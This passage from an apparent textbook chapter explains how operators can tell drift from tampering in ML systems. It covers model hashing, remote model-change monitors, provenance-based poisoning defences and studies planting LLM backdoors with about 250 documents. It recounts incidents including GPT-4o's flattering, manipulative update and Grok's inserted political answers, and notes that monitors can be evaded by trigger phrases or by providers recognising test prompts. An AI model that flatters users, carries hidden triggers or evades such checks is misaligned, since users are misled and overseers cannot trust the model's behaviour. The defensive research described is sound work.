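| Quarantine the new data | The filter stays out of date | Poisoned data from before the quarantine still affect the filter |
| Train a separate candidate model | The marketplace pays for training, and the live filter stays out of date in the meantime | The candidate learns from the attack, but does harm only if the team deploys it |
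| Test the candidate on protected data | The team may reject a useful model if the test contains too few new cases | The team may accept a model that fails only on the attacker's products |
| Return to a saved version | The filter loses what it has recently learned from honest data | Poisoning from before the save remains |

Quarantine here means that the marketplace stores the new reviews but doesn't train on them. It can still publish those that the current filter accepts. In the earlier battery example, the filter's error rate rose from 5.4% to 9% as battery reviews became more common. With 10,000 reviews a week, that is 360 extra errors a week, some of which retraining might have prevented. If the cause is an attack, quarantine protects the next model but doesn't stop fake reviews that already get past the current one, so the marketplace might also send reviews of the affected products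 to moderators.

A short quarantine also gives other evidence time to arrive, such as delivery records or customer complaints. But if a quarantine has no time limit, an attacker can keep the filter out of date by causing repeated alarms, so someone needs the authority to end it.

The team can train a candidate model on the quarantined data to see what the filter would learn without exposing customers to the result. The team then runs the candidate and the deployed filter on the same reviews and examines the ones where they disagree. If the candidate mainly corrects errors on bicycle reviews, it is probably learning about a real change. If it mainly begins to accept reviews of one seller's garden tools, the team should find out why before deploying it.

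For this comparison, the team needs protected data, meaning reviews whose labels outsiders can't influence. Moderators could label a random sample of reviews from confirmed buyers, and the marketplace could keep the sample out of training. Protected data from before the launch show only whether the candidate still handles familiar reviews, so moderators also need to label some recent reviews to test whether it has learned about bicycles.

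A good average result may hide a targeted attack. If a test set of 10,000 reviews contains 50 fake reviews of the garden tools and the candidate accepts all of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, and a one-point improvement on the other reviews would more than offset that. The team should also calculate results for individual products and sellers, especially those that prompted the alarm. Some will have too few reviews for a reliable estimate, so moderators may have to label more.

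Restoring a saved version of the model is faster than retraining it, but the team has to know when the problem started. If a campaign has been adding a few reviews each week for six months, last month's model has already learned from them. The team also has to exclude the suspect reviews from the training data, or the next weekly update will bring their effect back. If the parser is broken, the older model will receive the same garbled text and may handle it worse than the current one.

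A response that does little harm can be justified even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose an unnecessary quarantine does the marketplace 1 unit of harm, while training on a campaign's reviews does 20, all of which a quarantine would prevent. If p is the probability of an attack, quarantine is worthwhile when 20p > 1 − p, or p is above 4.8%. At the base rate of 1%, an alarm alone doesn't justify a quarantine. One sign of manipulation raises the probability to 8.3%, which is enough to justify one.

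Suspending the accounts that wrote the reviews needs stronger evidence. If suspension would prevent another 20 units of damage in an attack but cause 30 units of damage through lost customers when the accounts are honest, it is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack exceeds 60%. Two independent signs would not be enough, because they raise the probability to only 45%.

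## Checking whether the model or its instructions were changed

Investigators who look only at incoming data will miss a change to the model or to its system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before each conversation. How the marketplace can check for this depends on where the model runs. The marketplace runs the review filter on its own servers, so its engineers can inspect the filter's files. The moderators' AI agent uses a language model on another company's servers, so the marketplace sees only the model's answers.

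### Hashes, signatures and change records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of a model file changes about half the bits of its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The marketplace can record the filter's hash when it approves a release and calculate it again whenever a server loads the file. If the two hashes match, the files are identical. This would stop a doctored model published under the label "latest", because its hash would not match the approved one.

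An attacker who can replace both the model and its recorded hash will pass this check. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher uses a private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, but that person may have stolen the key. An attacker can also reinstall an older signed release with a known weakness unless the server checks the version.

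Both methods cover only the files the operator includes. For a language model, these should be the weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt, the settings and the software that runs the model. If someone edits the prompt in the memory of a running server, the file on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches.

| What happened | Hash of the files, compared with the approved one | Signature |
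|---|---|---|
| An outsider replaces the model file | Differs | Invalid |
| An employee with the signing key signs an unapproved prompt | Differs | Valid |
| The team approves an update that makes the model worse | Matches | Valid |
| A fault in the hardware makes the servers miscalculate answers | Matches | Valid |

Neither method shows that an authorised change was harmless. If the weekly retraining data include bought reviews, the marketplace will hash and sign the poisoned filter like any other release. It can find the harm only by testing the filter, for example on protected data.

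A record of who changed what, when, and with whose approval can link a drop in quality to a particular change. It is much less useful if employees can change the system without creating an entry.

### Comparing a remote model with a reference

A customer who uses a model remotely cannot hash its weights file to check for changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to check such a model from its answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the remote service and to a reference copy that runs the published weights, then applies a two-sample test to the answers. Repetition is necessary because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

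The test uses maximum mean discrepancy. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). For example, "The battery lasts two days" and "The battery lasts all week" match at three of five positions. The test reports a difference if answers from the same source match at clearly more positions than answers from different sources.

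In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each of which asked the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia. They collected an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, and allowed false alarms in 5% of tests. They then tried the test on models they had altered in one of two ways. Some had a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Others had been compressed by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computation.

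The median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, so a test would miss a typical alteration about one time in four. Power was much lower for the mildest compression, from 32 bits per weight to 16.

The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject had changed the model's answers on another. An attacker who fine-tunes a model may therefore leave traces in unrelated answers, although the experiment didn't include attackers who tried to avoid this. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. The test detected every swap except some between models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

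Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The endpoints covered nine providers and four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and 11 of the 31 (35%) did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

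Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. The quantisation may have been too mild to detect, or the tested endpoints may not have used it. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

For closed models, whose weights are not public, the test has to use earlier answers from the same service as its reference. It can then show that the model has changed since those answers were collected, but not that it was the advertised model to begin with. The customer should keep the original answers as the reference, rather than replacing them with newer ones, so that the test can detect a slow change.

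*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, using official answers as the reference. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's both differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a seller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts it samples.

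### Cheaper monitoring

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Model Equality Testing every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, and describes a monitor that reduces this to $0.14. Before a model generates a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The monitor sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records these logarithms. They vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside a varying number of others. The monitor therefore averages several readings and uses a permutation test to compare the averages.

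The researchers built their own benchmark from 290 altered versions of five small models, many of them changed only very slightly. The new method separated altered models from the originals with a ROC AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing.

The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. One of the 37 was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not. The detection rule compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next 24, so it might have missed a change phased in over several weeks. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

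Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by using prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a model gives the first of them a score that is higher by Δ. If it chooses between the two at temperature T, the setting that controls randomness, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

When the difference Δ between the logits of two possible first tokens is 0, each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises Δ to 0.05, the favored token's probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99%, so a prompt that used to produce two different first tokens now nearly always produces one.

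To find such prompts, the monitor sends many very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. It collects 50 reference answers for each of five prompts, and later requests three new answers for each. If two tokens are exactly tied, the model will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If the answers are independent, it would happen on all five prompts by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

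On an expanded version of the benchmark, this method reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to the lowest temperature, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. According to Together AI's public change log, one occurred because the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The researchers do not explain the remaining five.

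### What a difference may mean

Compression, a bug, an update and tampering can all make a remote model answer differently. Compression rounds the weights, which slightly changes the probability of each token. A bug in the serving software or further training by the developer or an attacker can also change these probabilities, and an extra line in the system prompt can do so without changing the weights. As with drift and manipulation, no test on the answers can distinguish two causes that produce the same distribution of answers. The two cheaper monitoring methods aim only to detect a change, not to identify its cause.

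A customer can narrow down the cause of a change by comparing several providers of the same model. If one provider's answers change while the others' stay the same, the cause probably lies in that provider's servers or its copy of the model. If all the providers' answers change on the same day, an update by the developer is more likely. Neither pattern shows whether somebody intended harm.

A monitor can also miss a change that matters. An attacker may train a model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and the test prompts may never contain that phrase. A provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model. A company's chatbot may also have a system prompt that is absent from its API, the interface other programs use to reach the model, so tests sent through the API would miss a change to that prompt. The marketplace should therefore send its test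 prompts through the product its moderators use, with the same settings.

### Claude's infrastructure bugs

Providers have published explanations of several changes that users noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers complaints about its Claude models that began in early August that year. Some users received worse answers than before, and a few saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load, so it evidently expected readers to suspect this.

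Anthropic found three bugs. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, which produced the foreign characters. The third was an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. This error sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. None of these bugs required a change to the weights, so a hash of the weights could have matched throughout.

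Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. An outside test would also have had trouble detecting the decline, because with 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from those servers on average. A sample taken in the worst hour would have contained about 40.

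The evidence was strongest for the compiler error. Engineers wrote a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on Google's TPU chips, and shared it with the compiler's developers, who could run it themselves. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Customers could have checked part of the account. The foreign characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service, so comparing it with the version of Claude that Amazon sells would have suggested a problem in the servers. Customers could not check the routing figures or the statement that Anthropic never lowers quality on purpose.

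### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. It did the same when Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" She told Newsday (2025) that somebody had evidently hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points. The investor Paul Graham thought the behavior looked like a bug from a recent software update.

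Grok's developer, xAI, then published a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, circumventing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. If this is correct, the incident was manipulation by someone with inside access. The statement did not include the person's name or the inserted text.

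Golbeck's test supported the conclusion that somebody had added an instruction, but only xAI's internal records could show whether the company had approved it. Grok's own explanations were weaker evidence. According to SpaceDaily, Grok wrote to one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. It may have been repeating its prompt, but a language model can also produce a plausible explanation without any record of what happened. Grok later wrote that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but by then it could have been repeating news about itself.

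xAI promised to prevent employees from changing Grok's prompt without review and began publishing the prompts. Two months later, it blamed another line in the prompt for antisemitic posts by Grok. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the published history. Publishing prompts helps outsiders only if the published text is the one in use. Because xAI was still publishing prompts by hand, Willison recommended that it publish each one automatically when it goes into use.

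Outsiders could check even less at most other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic published prompts and logged changes to them, but the prompts did not apply to its API.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users found the updated model excessively flattering. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user rejected the company's first explanation, called the flattery "manipulation" and asked for an account of how the model changed from day to day.

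OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an authorised update that went through normal review. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI changed the model deliberately but did not intend the flattery, so the case is closer to a fault than to an attack. Checking the model's hash and signature would have confirmed only that users were getting the version OpenAI had approved.

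The timing is good evidence that the update caused the change, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. Which part of the update was responsible is less certain. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model with each change left out in turn.

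An attacker with many accounts could also use ratings to manipulate a model, but OpenAI reported no sign of this. Outsiders could not rule it out because they had no access to the ratings or training records. They could still show a change in the model by comparing its answers with ones they had saved. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes gave too little detail.

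### Claude Code in 2026

A similar case followed in 2026. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its programming assistant Claude Code and two related products.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Only the second change contained a programming error. Anthropic chose the other two deliberately and underestimated their drawbacks.

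Users could learn about the first change from a message in the product. The deletion bug was harder to find, and even Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions engineers used for testing.

Engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each, much as counterfactual model testing undoes one fault at a time. The new instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set now showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might make the model less capable.

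According to Anthropic, none of the three changes affected the API, so a customer who monitored only the API would not have detected them, no matter how sensitive its tests were.

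## Checking where training data came from

When the marketplace signs a new review filter, the signature also covers whatever the filter learned from bought reviews. The detectors in earlier sections look for such reviews by their appearance, but a careful seller can make them look ordinary. Another approach is to check who supplied each record and whether anyone altered it on the way. For example, if the marketplace itself records which device sent each review, a seller can't easily hide that forty reviews came from one phone.

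Provenance is the record of where a piece of training data came from and how it reached the system. The supplier and the route need separate checks, because a dishonest supplier can send false data that arrives unaltered, and an intruder can alter an honest supplier's data on a server.

### Testing one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned this idea into a filter for training data. Until then, they write, organisations had mainly used provenance to investigate attacks that had already done their damage. The filter needs records of origin that the attacker can't forge and a small trusted set of correctly labelled examples. It works in four steps:

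1. Engineers group the untrusted records by some feature of their origin, such as the sensor, the user account or the firmware version.
2. They train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all of them except one group.
3. They compare the accuracy of the two models on the trusted set.
4. If the model does better without the group, they discard the group and go on to the next one.

Suppose the marketplace's moderators have labelled a trusted set of 300 reviews. A filter trained on all the training data classifies 255 of them correctly. When the engineers retrain it without the reviews from one internet address, it gets 273 right, so they discard those reviews. When they leave out the reviews from another address instead, it gets 252 right, so they keep those.

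An earlier defence, Reject on Negative Impact, tested records one at a time. A single record among 1,000 hardly changes a model, so random variation can hide the harm it does. Removing 100 records from one source has a more visible effect. Testing by source also saves work, since 1,000 records from ten sources require ten comparisons instead of 1,000.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on simulated networks of devices, in which compromised devices sent only poisoned records and the rest sent only clean ones. The table gives the final model's accuracy on an artificial two-class problem when each device supplied 50 records.

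| Devices compromised | Trained on clean records only | No filter | Record-by-record filter | Filter by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

With 30% of the devices compromised, the unfiltered model did no better than chance, and filtering by device recovered about half of the lost accuracy. With 10% compromised, however, filtering by device lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. The filter discards 50 good records each time it rejects an uncompromised device, and Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes can be very harmful.

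The amount of trusted data also matters. In one experiment, the filter needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no filter, and about 280 to nearly match a model trained only on clean data. In another, with handwritten digits, it nearly matched such a model with 150 trusted records, which was more than the 120 records in the training set. An operator with that many trusted records could train on them directly, but the paper doesn't compare the filter with this simpler option.

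### Sources that cover for each other

An operator without trusted data can split each source's records at random, using half for training and half for evaluation. When testing a source, the operator has to remove its records from both halves, because any left in the evaluation half will affect that source's result.

Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that places a boundary between two classes on a line. The true boundary is at 0, but false labels from a dishonest source have moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing that source's data from the training half moves the boundary back to −0.20, close to the true one. Yet measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contains the source's false labels. Removing those labels too raises measured accuracy to 93%, which shows that the source was harmful.

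In a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, the same group tested this version on handwritten digits. The filter improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% the model did no better than it did without the filter.

The follow-up also describes how two sources can defeat the test. In a simulation, source A supplied 40 falsely labelled records that helped push the boundary to 4.54. Source B supplied another 40, placed between the true boundary and the false one. Dropping A moved the boundary back towards its true position, so the model disagreed with B's false labels and measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. This made A look valuable. B could use a similar trick to make an honest source look harmful.

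In this example the test still catches B. Once B is removed, A loses its protection, so Baracaldo and colleagues suggest checking every source again whenever one turns out to be poisoned. With n sources, this takes roughly n² tests instead of n.

A paid review campaign is a harder problem, because it may use 300 accounts that post one review each. Grouping by account then means testing one record at a time. When there are many sources, the follow-up proposes adding each source to a random selection of 10 to 20 others, where it has more influence, and averaging the results over several trials. That helps only if the source has enough records to make a difference. The marketplace would do better to group the reviews by something the accounts share, such as a payment card, but it has to guess what they share.

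The test also compares overall accuracy, so it can miss a campaign for one seller's garden tools, just as a test of a candidate model can.

### Authenticating the whole pipeline

Source-grouped filtering fails if an attacker can change the records of where the data came from. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) describe VAMP, a system that protects these records along with the data, the training software and the finished model. They adapted it from an earlier Microsoft system for authenticating photographs, video and audio.

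Every object in VAMP has a manifest, a signed file that contains the object's hash and can point to the manifests of the objects it came from. The process runs as follows:

1. The creator of a dataset hashes the data and labels and signs a manifest for them.
2. The training software gets manifests in the same way.
3. Before training, the model's developer verifies the signatures and checks that the hashes match.
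4. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model, with pointers to the data and software.
5. Users verify the model before they run it, and can follow the pointers back to the original sources.

A large dataset can have a separate hash for each portion, so the developer can keep checking the data during training. A fine-tuned model links to the model it started from. If someone later finds poison in a dataset, the operator can follow these links in reverse to find every model that used it. VAMP also enters manifests in a shared ledger to preserve the order of publication, which a signature alone can't establish because the signer may have set the clock wrong.

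Suppose the marketplace exports its reviews and signs the file every Sunday. If an intruder changes 40 labels from "fake" to "genuine" on Monday, the hash no longer matches and the developers know not to train on the file. But bought reviews that were already on the site on Sunday are part of the signed export and pass the check.

Stokes and colleagues claim to mitigate only one class of data poisoning, though their paper's title suggests a broader defense. They assume that the operating systems, the manifest database and the authorities that issue signing certificates are secure. They built VAMP as a web service but report no experiment in which anyone attacked it.

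Government agencies now recommend similar measures. On 22 May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that associates slow change with drift and abrupt change with attacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) lists the NSA's partners as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to read the guidance.

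According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance names three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. It recommends controls for four phases of an AI system's life. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) reports that the controls include tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to verify trusted revisions.

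Signatures and provenance help with the first two risks but do little about drift, since a dataset with valid signatures can still be out of date. Alston & Bird advise organisations to set up reviews across several departments, which could help where one team watches for drift and another for attacks.

### Tracing a failure back to a contributor

A manifest can show which datasets went into a model, but after a failure the operator also wants to know which one was responsible. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question for organisations that train a model together without revealing their data to one another. Hospitals might do this to build a cancer detector. The training servers use cryptographic protocols to compute on data they can't read, so nobody can search the records for poisoned data.

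An earlier tool, Camel, estimates how the model would behave without each contributor's data and checks whether the error would disappear. Like the test of sources A and B, this can fail when more than one contributor's data carries the attack. If two contributors hold copies of the same poisoned records, removing either one's data may leave the error in place.

UTrace instead compares the effects of individual records. In training, each record pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After a user reports a wrong answer, UTrace calculates the direction that would make the model more likely to give that answer. Each training record then gets the score

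score = sum over saved versions of the model of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between the two directions).

The learning rate is the size of the training step at that point. The cosine is 1 when the record pushes the model straight towards the wrong answer, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. For a given set of saved versions, the score doesn't depend on whether other contributors hold copies of the record.

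A contributor's score is the average of its k highest record scores. Suppose 50 of a contributor's 5,000 records are poisoned and score 0.8, and the rest score 0. The average over all its records is 0.008, but the average of the top 32 is 0.8. Rose and colleagues found that a k of 32 worked well for several attacks on images.

They tested UTrace with ten attacks on four datasets of images, malware and film reviews. In the main experiments, ten contributors supplied the data, and one to four of them were malicious. The accusation threshold was meant to keep false accusations at 0.1% when the model made an ordinary mistake. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that UTrace identified on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs.

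| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Removal method, one malicious | Removal method, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: mislabelled images with a visible trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation: mislabelled images of one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew: small changes to correctly labelled images, aimed at particular inputs | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
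| Sleeper Agent: small changes to correctly labelled images, which plant a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

The removal method has the better figures for BadNets, but with one malicious contributor it also flagged 2.5% of the honest ones, compared with 0.02% for UTrace. It did much worse against attacks the researchers designed to exploit its weaknesses. It found 22% of single attackers who added random label noise to a BadNets attack, while UTrace found 99%.

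Both methods did badly when the attacker kept the labels correct and changed the images only slightly. When four malicious contributors used Witches' Brew, none exceeded UTrace's threshold, but one of them was at the top of its ranking every time. Investigators could use such a ranking to decide whose data to examine first, although it wouldn't justify an accusation.

The cryptography makes UTrace slow. With protection against servers that break the protocol, preparing the CIFAR-10 records for tracing took 1,372 hours on a local network, and each trace then took about three minutes. A marketplace that can already read its own data could calculate the same scores without the cryptography.

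UTrace can start only after somebody notices a failure. It also assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious and that the person who reports the failure is honest. Its score measures how much a contributor's data influenced an error, not whether the contributor intended it. A hospital whose software had swapped two diagnosis codes might score as high as one that had falsified them, so investigators would still have to examine how the hospital produced its labels.

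### A backdoor from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Until the attacker uses the trigger, there is no failure to trace. Researchers used to assume that planting a backdoor required control of a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents.

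Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and ran every configuration three times.

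Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested for this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

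The average increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

Further experiments gave similar results. The researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. This attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

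### Why a shift detector would miss it

A detector that compares two large samples would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document were that long, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. Adding 250 can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by at most 0.0000016. With a million documents in each sample, the alarm limit is 0.0019, over 1,000 times that change. Even with 155 million in each sample, the limit would be about 100 times the change.

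A monitor that tracks errors would do no better, because the model works normally until someone uses the trigger. Source-grouped filtering has the same difficulty, since a trusted test set is unlikely to contain a phrase that only the attacker knows. This filtering would also require retraining a large language model for every source.

Kloft and Laskov's limit on how far an attacker can move an average doesn't help either, because a language model can learn what follows a rare phrase while its other behaviour stays almost the same.

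Content screening might catch this particular attack, because several hundred random tokens look nothing like normal writing. Anthropic also points out that the attacker has to choose the documents first, while the defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. It considers getting documents into the training data a bigger obstacle than writing 250 of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

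Records of origin become useful once an investigator has found a poisoned document. The investigator can use them to find other pages from the same site and the models trained on those pages. The records would help less if the attacker had used 250 unrelated sites.

### What the result leaves open

The researchers chose gibberish, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

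In the 2026 preprint *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers planted backdoors during pretraining and then put the models through three stages of clean training to make them into agents. They tested two designs for the poisoned text. One produced a backdoor that survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the other produced a much weaker backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of the clean models' scores, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the attack. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times its share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. So the experiment shows that a pretraining backdoor can survive later clean training, but not that 250 documents are enough to create one that does.

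*SilentCall* (2026) examined fine-tuning instead, using hidden triggers that make an agent call a tool. Across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near this boundary, success depended on the random seed, and the training loss showed no sign of it. So 250 is not a universal threshold, and the number required seems to depend on the behaviour and the kind of training.

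### A known source with a disputed effect

The Pravda network is a known source of false claims, but its effect on chatbots is disputed. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately flooding the web with articles to influence chatbots, and that the effort was succeeding.

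Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study that the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published in August 2025. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They attribute these references mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot's search may find hardly anything except the network's articles.

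The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different chatbots and questions. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Neither study could examine the chatbots' training data, so neither could establish whether a false answer came from training. When a chatbot cited no page, they also couldn't establish whether the answer came from a search.

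The two explanations are also compatible, since flooding the web should work best on subjects that few others write about. But they require different responses. If a model learned the claims in training, the developer would have to remove the articles and train it again. If it found them through a search, blocking the sites would be quicker. In a data void, blocking the sites could stop the chatbot from repeating the false claim, but the chatbot would still have no reliable source for an answer.

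## Ranking an agent's memories by where they came from

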